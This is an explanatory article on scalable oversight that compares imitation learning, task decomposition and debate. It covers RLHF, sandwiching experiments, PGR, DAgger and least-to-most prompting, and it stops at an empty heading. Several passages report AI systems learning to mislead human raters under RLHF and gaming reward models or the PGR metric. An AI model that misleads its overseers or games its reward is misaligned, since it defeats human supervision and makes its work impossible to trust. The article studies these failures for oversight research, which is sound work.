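# Scalable oversight methods compared: imitation of a teacher, task decomposition and debate

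## The problem of supervising a system that can do more than its supervisor

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that its supervisor cannot do or check alone. Dario Amodei and colleagues introduced the term in a 2016 paper, which considered how people should direct their attention when they can look at only a small part of what a system does in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to ability, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, notes that the field has no clear consensus on what the term includes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight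 protocols in production.

The difficulty starts with the training signal, meaning the demonstrations, labels or rewards a system learns from. A program can compute the signal for a game of Go from the rules, but nobody can write such a program for a helpful reply, so people supply the signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3, a language model that had learned only to predict the next word of text. A team of 40 contractors first wrote the replies they would want to see, and the model learned to imitate them on about 13,000 training prompts, a method called behaviour cloning. The contractors then ranked different outputs from the model on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, they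 trained the language model on 31,000 more prompts with no further human input. The reward model scored each output, and training made high-scoring outputs more likely. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Rating requires less skill from the overseer (the person or trusted model that supplies the supervision) than demonstrating does, since an overseer can recognise the better of two summaries without being able to write either. It can also be faster. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, collected comparisons three times as fast as demonstrations. But a rating is only as good as the rater's ability to recognise a good result, and raters lack that ability for some work. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in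 *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such work "beyond human scale" and give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. One person can neither do the work nor take in enough of the material to judge someone else's attempt. Waiting a decade to see how the economy turned out would give a signal, but far too slowly to learn from.

An overseer who cannot do a task cannot demonstrate it, so the failure is at least visible. The same overseer can still rate the system's outputs, but the ratings then measure how good the outputs look. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists common causes of bad ratings, such as lack of time and inattention, and adds that different raters can make the same mistakes, in which case averaging over more raters does not help. Training then pushes the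 system towards outputs that the raters wrongly approve.

It is unclear how strongly training on human approval pushes systems to mislead people in practice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check a system's answers before and after training on a stand-in for human ratings. The checkers had three minutes for a question about a long story and ten for a computer program. After training, they accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs, though barely more of the answers were correct. Those figures are probably inflated. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the code that the system in training was given only the opening of each story, which was too little to settle the question in roughly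 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model, which scored the answers, was given none of the story, so the system could learn little except how to sound right. When they supplied the full text in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training and the system stopped gaming the reward. They did not rerun the study with people, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

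### Ten minutes with a summary of a novel

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by what the overseer can do. For tasks a person can perform, such as labelling a picture, demonstrations are enough. In a second group are tasks a person cannot perform but can judge once they are finished. Few people could work out the motor commands for a robot's backflip, but almost anyone can see whether the robot landed one. In a third group, a person needs help to judge even the finished answer, because its flaws are too subtle or there is too much material to check.

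The same task can fall in any of these places, depending on who oversees it. Suppose an AI system with access to a 300-page novel writes a summary of it, and an overseer who has not read the novel has ten minutes to decide whether the summary is accurate. Someone who knew the novel well could write a summary unaided, and someone who read it last month could probably judge one. This overseer can do neither. Bowman and colleagues put ordinary reading speed at 15 to 30 minutes for 5,000 words. At that speed, and at 300 words a page, the overseer could read six to eleven pages in the time available.

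Wu and colleagues faced this problem when they trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books that averaged more than 100,000 words. They estimated that having people read each book in full would have made every data point over 50 times as expensive. Checking is slow even for people who have read the book. For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues hired people who had already read a recent novel for pleasure to check five machine-written summaries of it, claim by claim. This took about 11 hours per book, or a little over two hours per summary, though some of that time went on finding quotations to support each verdict. About half of the false claims the researchers analysed needed indirect reasoning to refute. One summary described a mother confronting the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript, which never happens in the novel. No single page shows that a scene is missing, so an overseer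 who reads only random passages will not catch the error.

Researchers have proposed three broad answers for an overseer in this position.

- **Imitation:** a teacher who can do the task writes good summaries, and the student system learns to output what the teacher would have written.
- **Decomposition:** the overseer splits the job into parts small enough to handle, such as one chapter and the few sentences that summarise it.
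- **Debate:** two systems argue over whether the summary is accurate, and the overseer acts as judge, spending the ten minutes on the passages they dispute.

Behaviour cloning and least-to-most prompting were first developed for purposes other than oversight. Behaviour cloning goes back to work in the 1990s on teaching machines by example. It is the baseline that any more sophisticated method has to beat. It is also a training step in one such method, the iterated amplification of Christiano and colleagues, where a model repeatedly learns to imitate an overseer who has copies of that same model to help. Least-to-most prompting, in which a language model lists easier subproblems and then solves them in order, was developed to get more right answers out of the model. It is included here as a case of decomposition that already works with ordinary language models, which is how the course summary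 *AGISF Week 4* presents it. It involves no overseer, so its successes show that a model can use the subproblems but leave open whether a person could check them.

### Imitating a capability gap

To score these methods, experimenters need ground truth, a known correct answer that they keep from the overseer. Nobody has that answer for tasks that are beyond everyone, so researchers choose tasks where somebody does know it. They then create a capability gap artificially by arranging for the system to be able to do more on the task than the overseer can do alone.

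One way to create a gap between judge and system is to hide information from the judge. In *QuALITY*, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, the experimenter can let the systems read the story but not the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) contrasts earlier experiments that gave the judge a brief look at the story with *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the judge could not read it at all. The two designs led to opposite conclusions about debate, which the 2024 paper attributes partly to the size of the gap. Hiding the text is easy and gives clear scores, but the judge lacks only access. The same person could answer the question given the story and half an hour, whereas access to a proof would not be enough for a judge who could not follow it.

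Another way is to use a weaker model as the overseer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites such work by Kenton and colleagues, in which weak language models judged strong ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as the teacher and a large one as the student. These experiments need no human participants, so they can be run quickly and with any size of capability gap. Burns and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the analogy. Future systems will probably know in detail how people behave, including their mistakes, so they may copy a human overseer's errors more easily than today's student models copy a small model's errors. Today's large models also learned from text in which people had already done many of the test tasks well, which may make their abilities unusually easy to draw out.

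The third way keeps people involved. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021 under the name "sandwiching", and *Confirmation bias* (2025) finds an earlier version of the idea in a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell. The researcher picks a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants use the oversight technique under test to try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help. The experts check only afterwards whether it worked. Cotra's example was whether a group of people with no medical training, and no access to a doctor or a textbook, could get a language model to give only sound medical advice.

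Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment, in a simplified form. They used QuALITY, which asks questions about a story, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read it, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often call for specialist knowledge. Answer keys replaced the experts. Five participants per task answered 100 questions while chatting freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, then another 100 without it. The researchers tested only conversation, which they chose as a trivial baseline.

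| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Expert level (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the assistant scored higher than either people or the assistant alone, beating the model's best result on each task by about ten points. Some of their tactics would be useful to the overseer with the novel. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation that supported its answer, then searched the story for it. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model on isolated facts and to distrust its long chains of reasoning.

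On MMLU, the participants also went from slightly underconfident on their own to overconfident with the assistant. Their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent, while their accuracy rose only from 57 to 75 per cent. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent on 84 MMLU questions but was right on only 81 per cent of those, so the group was nearly certain of about 16 wrong answers. On QuALITY, the combined vote was right on 88 per cent of the questions where it reached maximum confidence. The voting rule may explain part of this overconfidence, because it multiplies the participants' probabilities as if their errors were independent, even though they all consulted the same assistant. But the researchers also saw individuals accept false claims because the claims sounded plausible. Overconfidence matters as much as accuracy for oversight, since an overseer without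 an answer key has to rely on confidence alone.

The gains should be discounted somewhat. The researchers dropped one participant from each group of five because those two people scored higher alone (84 and 89 per cent) than the model did. This kept the remaining participants weaker than the model, as sandwiching requires, but introduced a selection effect. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which no overseer of a superhuman system would, though their accuracy hardly improved between the first and second halves of the work. More fundamentally, sandwiching needs tasks on which experts still beat the model, and there are fewer of these as models improve. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies a more open-ended task, in which non-experts steer a model as it writes the requirements document for a software product, though such a document is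 much easier to assess than the finished software.

### How much of the gap a method closes

Accuracy alone does not tell a reader how hard the task was or how much room there was to improve. Burns and colleagues therefore introduced the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has kept:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

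Here "weak" is the weak teacher's score, "student" is the score of a strong model trained on that teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the score of the same strong model trained on ground truth. Suppose a weak model judges summaries of novels correctly 60 per cent of the time. A strong model trained on its labels reaches 72 per cent, but would reach 90 per cent if trained on the true answers. The student has closed 12 points of the 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.4. The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it matches the ceiling. Applying the same arithmetic to Bowman and colleagues' individual participants, with the expert estimates as the ceiling, gives about 0.55 on MMLU and 0.63 on QuALITY, although no student model was trained in that study.

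A ratio like this can make a small gain look large. If the ceiling in the example were 63 per cent, a student at 62.7 would score 0.9 for a gain of less than three points. The ratio also encourages tuning methods to the test. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to raise the PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, whereas two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days with existing methods. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production-scale Anthropic model, the gain was half a point, within the noise. On a mathematics dataset, the agents found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, which gave them a shortcut that did not use the weak teacher.

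PGR also suits some methods better than others because it requires a trained student. Debate experiments usually report how often the judge picks the right answer, so their results cannot be compared directly with PGR figures. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that existing experiments, particularly those on debate, do not generalise to other protocols. It proposes the agent score difference, which measures how much more a mechanism rewards a system for telling the truth than for deceiving the judge.

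## Imitation: the overseer shows the system what to do

Much of machine learning is imitation, although people rarely call it that. Behaviour cloning is the clearest example, but Christiano (2016) points out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems also copy the people who labelled the pictures, and translation systems copy human translators.

The teacher, who may be the overseer or someone the overseer trusts, does the task many times. Researchers record each situation $s$ together with the action $a$ that the teacher took in it, which gives them a set of $N$ pairs. The student is a model $\pi$ that assigns a probability to every action available in a situation. Training adjusts it to make this average as small as possible:

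$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The loss on a single pair is zero if the student gave the teacher's action a probability of 1. It is about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 at a probability of 0.01, so the loss is largest when the student gave the teacher's action a very low probability. The formula does not measure whether the task went well, which is convenient when people can do something but cannot put the standard into words. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

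An early case is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It took as input a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser reading from a laser range finder, and output one of 45 steering directions. Collecting enough varied footage of real roads was impractical, so the teacher at this stage was a program that drew 1,200 artificial road scenes and supplied the correct steering for each (Pomerleau 1989, *ALVINN*). On new artificial scenes the network came within two steering units of the right answer about 90 per cent of the time, and it drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

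Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version in which a person took over as teacher. The person drove the van at about four miles per hour while the network trained on the current camera image and the driver's current steering direction. After about five minutes, the network could steer alone at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

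Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is the same procedure applied to text. The situation is the prompt plus the reply so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so adding up $-\log \pi$ over the tokens gives $-\log$ of the probability of the reply. Lowering the loss therefore makes the teacher's complete reply more likely. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. The contractors who wrote replies for OpenAI in the first stage of the training that Ouyang and colleagues describe were teachers in this sense. For an agent that uses tools, the situation also includes every earlier action and its result, so a single software repair yields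 many pairs of situation and action.

### Why small errors compound

A driver who stays in the middle of the lane never shows the network how to get back there. Pomerleau saw this problem in 1989, before he had trained a network on a human driver. The network's steering will sometimes be slightly off, which puts the van in a position missing from the training data, where the network is more likely to go wrong again. Errors don't compound this way in ordinary image classification, because a wrong label on one picture does not change the next picture.

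Pomerleau's remedy was to shift each camera image in software, producing 14 extra images in which the van seemed too far left or right, and to correct the steering direction to match. This worked because the geometry of a road is simple enough for a formula to give the correction. Nobody has a comparable formula for how to continue a half-written summary that already contains a false sentence.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from a student's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty of at most 1, and the student departs from the teacher with probability ε in the situations that the teacher's own behaviour leads to. The student's expected total penalty is then at most εT² higher than the teacher's. Roughly, the student can first go wrong at any of T steps,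 with a chance of about ε at each, and a mistake can spoil up to T steps.

With an error rate of ε = 0.01 and a task of T = 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100 wasted steps. That is every step in the task, so the bound rules out nothing. A bound that grew only in proportion to T would be 0.01 × 100 = 1. If errors are independent, the chance of a run without any error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. In the other 63 per cent of runs, the number of wasted steps depends on whether the student recovers. Averaged over all runs, a student that recovers at once from each error wastes one step, while one that never recovers from its first error wastes about 37.

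Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a repair called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The teacher labels the situations that the student actually reaches:

1. The teacher does the task, and the student trains on the recorded pairs as in ordinary cloning.
2. The student attempts the task. In early rounds the teacher may take some of the steps, so that a poor student does not wander off into situations that will never matter.
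3. The teacher goes through the situations that came up and gives, for each one, the action the teacher would have taken.
4. Researchers add these pairs to all the earlier ones and retrain the student on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the version that does best on a validation test.

The student's extra cost is now at most about uTε, plus a constant. ε is the error rate on the situations collected over the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can correct a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. In the example, the bound is about 1 instead of 100, leaving aside the constant. If the teacher can't correct the mistake, for example because the van is already in a ditch, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the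 one for cloning.

DAgger also gives the student more data, which could explain its advantage. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its source on a robotics task. With 26,373 labels from the teacher's own runs, the student scored 66.7 per cent on 511 test scenes. With the same number of labels on situations that students had reached, the score was 87.8 per cent. Increasing the labels from the teacher's own runs to 111,555 raised the score only to 78.8 per cent.

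The method also works for language models, but with smaller gains. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fix real software bugs, with a larger model as teacher. At each turn, either the teacher or the student acted, chosen at random, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. Whichever acted, the student was trained to match the teacher's choice. On a standard test, the student with 4 billion parameters fixed 27.3 per cent of the bugs and the one with 8 billion fixed 29.8 per cent. Both figures are nearly four percentage points above the best alternative, in which the student worked alone and the teacher scored its output token by token.

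DAgger requires a teacher who stays available throughout training and can say what to do in bad situations that the teacher would never have caused. It also treats all of the teacher's instructions as correct. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) criticizes this because a teacher model makes its own mistakes, which the student then learns.

### Does a longer task have to go worse?

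The quadratic bound motivated a long line of work on methods like DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that plain cloning works better than its reputation suggests, provided it uses the logarithmic loss given above.

The older analysis fixes the error rate per step and lets the task get longer. Foster and colleagues look at whole runs. Suppose the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation. Teacher and student then behave identically until their first disagreement, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether one follows the student's run or the teacher's. Demonstrations by the teacher are therefore informative about the student's own runs after all. Minimising the logarithmic loss amounts to fitting the probabilities of entire runs, and the chance of any disagreement during a run falls in proportion to the number of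 demonstrations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is:

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left-hand side is the student's shortfall, the teacher's expected total reward minus the student's. $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate students that training chooses among, and $n$ is the number of demonstrated runs. The length of the task matters only through $R$. If every step can earn up to 1, $R$ equals the length and the right-hand side grows linearly with length, as with DAgger. If the run gets a single score of up to 1 at the end, as a summary might, $R$ is 1 and the right-hand side does not depend on length.

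This result depends on strong assumptions. One of the candidate students must behave exactly like the teacher. The student must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, or $|\Pi|$ grows with length. Finally, the teacher must be deterministic, which no human writer is. If the teacher's choices vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length when every step earns reward. Having the teacher label the situations the student reaches does not remove that worst case. For a run with a single score, length still does not matter, but the shortfall shrinks more slowly as demonstrations accumulate.

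Foster and colleagues tested this by training students to copy neural-network teachers of the same design. Longer runs did not noticeably increase the students' shortfall on a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but they did increase it on a toy language task that involved closing a string of brackets in the right order. The researchers attributed this increase to the teacher's behaviour becoming more complex as the strings got longer, which made it harder for any student to represent.

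The assumption that the student can represent the teacher is probably the one that fails most often. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when it fails, error again grows with the length of the sequence, and no objective that sums a loss over tokens can prevent this. The training data contain enough information to prevent it. But for one simple class of language model, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can come close to extracting that information, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

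*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in simulated walking robots. The teacher knew the robot's full physical state, but the student had only a few recent observations. As runs lengthened from 50 to 450 steps, the cloned students fell further behind, and the DAgger students did too, but by less. Similarly, human teachers often draw on knowledge that isn't in the prompt.

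In theory, errors can compound much faster when the student controls a machine that moves. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study actions that can take any value on a scale, such as the angle of a joint. They prove that a smooth, deterministic student's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. This is a worst case, and the walking figure that Foster and colleagues used also had continuous actions. Robot builders often reduce compounding error by having the student predict several actions at once. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes the benefit to predicting the teacher's actions from past situations, because a student that acts on delayed information gets the same reduction. The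 exponential result does not apply to text, which consists of discrete tokens.

### The case for imitation as a safe method

Imitation doesn't reward the student for flattery or for a confident tone that hides a gap, whereas training on ratings rewards outputs that fool the rater. In cloning, the teacher's answer is fixed before the student produces anything, and nobody scores the student's attempt. DAgger also avoids rewarding deception. The student's behaviour affects which situations the teacher labels, but the label is still what the teacher would do.

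Imitation also trains the system towards behaviour that the overseer already endorses. An overseer can read the demonstrations before training starts and remove the bad ones, whereas a reward model may give high scores to outputs that nobody has thought of yet. Christiano writes in *Against mimicry* that a copycat system "never does anything you wouldn't do." It will not plot to take over the world unless its user would have done so in its place. Christiano considers this kind of assurance exceptionally simple and robust.

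Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a version of this view for very advanced systems. They examine six published arguments that a system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and reject them all. The basic argument for safety is that no person has ever taken control of all humanity, and very few would let it die out if they had. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and such behaviour becomes less likely as the imitation improves.

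*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that people make decisions by planning, so a model that predicts those decisions well has probably learned something close to that process. The student would then contain a planner, and nothing in the loss guarantees that the planner would pursue the teacher's aims in situations outside the training data. This possible failure is a reason for caution about very capable imitators, but the paper does not show that training produces it.

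Compounding errors set a more ordinary limit. The claim that the student "never does anything you wouldn't do" is true only as far as the student copies the teacher accurately, and the loss measures accuracy only in situations the teacher visited. Once the student drifts into other situations, its behaviour is a guess at what the teacher would do. The assurance also applies only to cloning. OpenAI's contractors supplied demonstrations, but OpenAI then trained the same model on a reward, which brought back the incentive to please. And people do sometimes bluff, so a student that copies unfiltered human text also copies some bluffing.

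### When copying is harder than the job itself

*Against mimicry* is, as its title suggests, mainly an argument against the idea. Christiano starts with three objections that turn out to be manageable.

It may be unclear what it means for a person to be "in the AI's situation". Christiano's reply is to imagine the person operating the system by remote control, so that the person's outputs have the same format as the system's. The person will know things that the system does not, but the student can still predict the person's behaviour as well as its own inputs allow. (The results on teachers who know more than their students suggest that this reply is a little too quick.)

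The person may also be bad at the task. One suggestion is to have the student imitate a person who has help from another AI system, an idea that belongs with task decomposition. Finally, predicting what a human would do seems a roundabout way to solve a problem. Christiano answers that the system can use ordinary AI techniques to make the prediction. For instance, a planning algorithm can help it predict which plan a person will choose.

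Christiano takes seriously the objection that humans and machines have different abilities, so in any rich domain the machine will be unable to copy the human exactly. It may have to be a much better engineer than its teacher to reproduce the teacher's quirks. A close copy may also be useless. For example, arm movements that nearly match those that lift a glass might not lift it.

Christiano's example is a robot learning to stack blocks. The human teacher succeeds in 95 per cent of attempts, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5 per cent the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over in a way that looks almost exactly human. By many natural measures, the best imitation is a robot that fails every time, because the human sometimes fails but never stacks slowly. The cloning loss has this flaw too. The robot cannot produce a fast stack,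 so it can reduce the loss only on the failed demonstrations, which it does by making failure more likely. The human wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, but no demonstration shows this.

Comparing the student and teacher in a different way does not obviously help. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a scheme in which one program learns to tell the human's behaviour from the student's, and the student searches for behaviour that passes as human. In the blocks example, a robot that always fails is also the hardest to tell apart from the human, since a ten-second stack would reveal that it was a robot.

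Language models provide a milder case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a strong teacher can be a bad choice for a small student because the teacher's reasoning is too long or complex for the student to learn from. Small models often learn more from a smaller teacher's shorter reasoning.

Christiano thinks the most sensible response is to go back to maximising something. The system could infer what the human was trying to achieve and pursue that, or it could maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Either approach would get the blocks stacked. But imitation was meant to avoid the need for a rater's score, and a student that maximises one has a reason to make its work look right to the rater. Christiano accepts this as the only fallback researchers understood at the time, but still thinks it is worth trying to fix direct imitation.

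The objection is less damaging in practice than in the example. Language models produce text, as their teachers do, and they do it well enough that fine-tuning on demonstrations works. But the blocks problem should be worst where the student's abilities or information differ most from the teacher's, and those cases matter most for scalable oversight.

### The novel again

Imitation requires an overseer who can do the task or knows someone who can. The ten-minute overseer can neither read nor summarise a novel alone, and so has to find teachers who have read the books. At the reading speed given by Bowman and colleagues, a 90,000-word novel takes four and a half to nine hours. A modest set of 1,000 demonstrations, each on a different novel, would take 4,500 to 9,000 hours of reading before any writing. The overseer would also need some way to judge the teachers, because the loss trains the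 system to copy careless and careful summaries alike.

The teachers' summaries would also be missing some useful situations. Suppose the student's second sentence describes a scene that is not in the novel. A teacher who knows the book would never have written that sentence, so no demonstration shows how to continue from it, and the most likely continuation builds on the mistake. DAgger would have a teacher read the unfinished summary and say what should come next, perhaps a correction. The teacher would need to know this particular book and spend more time on it in every round.

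The student should also get the same text as the teachers. If the teachers read whole novels and the student receives only excerpts, the demonstrations will be full of details that the student can't get from its excerpts. The student then lowers its loss by producing plausible details of the same kind. It would learn to invent scenes fluently, even though no one rewarded it for deception.

If all this goes well, the student should write roughly as good a summary as its teachers would have, leaving aside whether students can surpass their teachers. The overseer with ten minutes still cannot check the summary of this novel, but can look at how often readers of other novels found the student's summaries accurate. That track record is decent evidence if the new novel resembles the earlier ones, but much weaker if, for example, only the new one has an unreliable narrator.

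## Decomposition: the overseer splits the task into manageable parts

Unlike imitation, which requires a teacher who can do the whole task, decomposition requires only someone who can split a problem into subproblems that are easier to solve or check, and then combine the answers. Least-to-most prompting applies this idea to a language model that is already trained, and the model splits the problem itself. Iterated amplification uses the idea to train a model, with a person doing the splitting.

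### Least-to-most prompting

In 2022, the usual way to get a language model to work through a problem was chain-of-thought prompting. The user puts a few solved problems in the prompt with the reasoning written out, and the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. This works well on problems about as hard as the examples, but often fails on harder ones.

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, proposed doing the work in two stages:

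1. The prompt shows how to split up some example problems and then gives the new problem. The model outputs a list of subproblems.
2. The prompt shows how to solve some example subproblems and then gives the first new one. The model's answer goes into the next prompt, along with the next subproblem, and so on down the list. The last item is the original problem.

One simple test of decomposition is to take the last letter of each word in a list and join the letters. For "think, machine, learning" the letters are k, e and g, so the answer is "keg". In the first stage, the model breaks the list into "think", then "think, machine", then the full list. In the second stage, it starts with the two-word list, finds k and e, and answers "ke". The next prompt includes that result, so the model only has to find the last letter of "learning" and add it to "ke" to get "keg". If the list had a fourth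 word, "reasoning", the extra step would be just as small, because the model would only have to add g to "keg".

With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model writes the last letter of every word, then joins them all at once. On one six-word list, it got all six letters right (t, e, y, s, y, s) but joined them into "teyssy" instead of "teysys".

Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on 500 random lists of each length, using code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. Each prompt had two solved examples, one with a list of two words and one with a list of three.

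| Words in the list | Accuracy with chain-of-thought (%) | Accuracy with least-to-most (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 6 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 39.8 | 76.4 |
| 12 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

The scores at either end of the table show how much each extra word cost. Between 4 and 12 words there are eight extra words, so the average share of accuracy that survived each one is the eighth root of the ratio between the two scores:

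$$\left(\frac{74.0}{94.0}\right)^{1/8} \approx 0.97 \qquad \left(\frac{31.8}{84.2}\right)^{1/8} \approx 0.89$$

Each added word therefore reduced the remaining accuracy by about 3 per cent with least-to-most prompting and about 11 per cent with chain-of-thought. Errors still accumulate, as they do when a student imitates a teacher over a long task, but much more slowly. Zhou and colleagues tested lists of no more than 12 words. If both rates held for lists of 30 words, least-to-most prompting would still be right about 43 per cent of the time and chain-of-thought less than 4 per cent.

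Even with eight worked examples, chain-of-thought prompting reached only 38.4 per cent on 12-word lists, still below least-to-most prompting. The remaining mistakes with least-to-most prompting were mostly errors in joining letters, such as adding w to "dte" and getting "dte". The method also depended on a model that could do the small steps. An older version of GPT-3, code-davinci-001, scored 19.6 per cent on 4-word lists and 0.1 per cent on 12-word lists, even with least-to-most prompting and four examples.

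### How much depends on the split

SCAN tests whether a system can translate commands into sequences of actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes jump, look, look, look. In the test's "length split", the required sequences are longer than those in the training set. On this split, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7 per cent with code-davinci-002, while chain-of-thought prompting scored 16.2 per cent. Both prompts had the same 14 translation examples, but the least-to-most method also used eight examples of how to break a long command into short ones. Earlier specialised systems had trained on more than 15,000 examples.

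SCAN is close to an ideal case, though. Its commands are built from about 20 words and about 20 grammar rules. Zhou and colleagues chose their 14 examples to cover everything a command can mean, so the model had to apply a complete set of rules to longer inputs.

The gains were much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. For this test, Zhou and colleagues merged the two stages into one prompt with a single two-step example. Least-to-most prompting scored 62.39 per cent and chain-of-thought 60.87 per cent. On problems that needed five or more steps, the scores were 45.23 and 39.07 per cent, but on two-step problems least-to-most was about two points worse. The overall advantage disappeared when they wrote more elaborate prompts with several examples from the same dataset (68.01 per cent for least-to-most, 68.61 for chain-of-thought). Most of the test problems then needed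 no more steps than the examples did, so the technique had little to add.

On DROP, which asks for numbers from a passage of text, the advantage was again large, at 73.42 against 59.56 per cent on passages about football and 82.45 against 74.77 per cent on the rest. Zhou and colleagues think this is because most of these questions are trivial to split. For instance, to find the total number of births in three ethnic groups, the model looks up the number for each group and adds them.

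"Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports two limits of prompting a model to split problems into parts. First, a prompt that shows how to split one kind of problem usually does not help with another. Examples from mathematics do not show a model how to split a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so someone has to write a new prompt for each domain. Second, even within mathematics, finding the split is often most of the solution. The model could solve almost every GSM8K problem that the method had failed on once a person wrote the split by hand. The paper adds that this is also true of people, who have mostly solved a problem once they know how to break it into parts they can solve.

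That second limit matters for oversight. If finding the split is most of the work, an overseer who can split a problem has already contributed a great deal. But the overseer may be unable to find the split when the problem is beyond their ability.

Ordinary language adds a difficulty, because its parts often do not make sense alone. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) applied the technique to CFQ, a test in which a system translates English questions into database queries. The phrase "a art director" in these machine-written questions needs different translations in different sentences, so the model cannot translate it first and insert the result later. They instead had the model parse the sentence into a tree, then work through a series of complete sentences, each more complex than the last. They also chose new examples for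 each question from a pool of 1,000. This method reached 95 per cent accuracy, against less than 91 for the best earlier system, using about 1 per cent of the training data, but it took much more engineering than SCAN had.

*Reason from Future* (2025) points out another weakness. The model writes its list of subproblems at the start and never changes it, even if an early answer shows that the list was wrong or left something out.

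### What became of the technique

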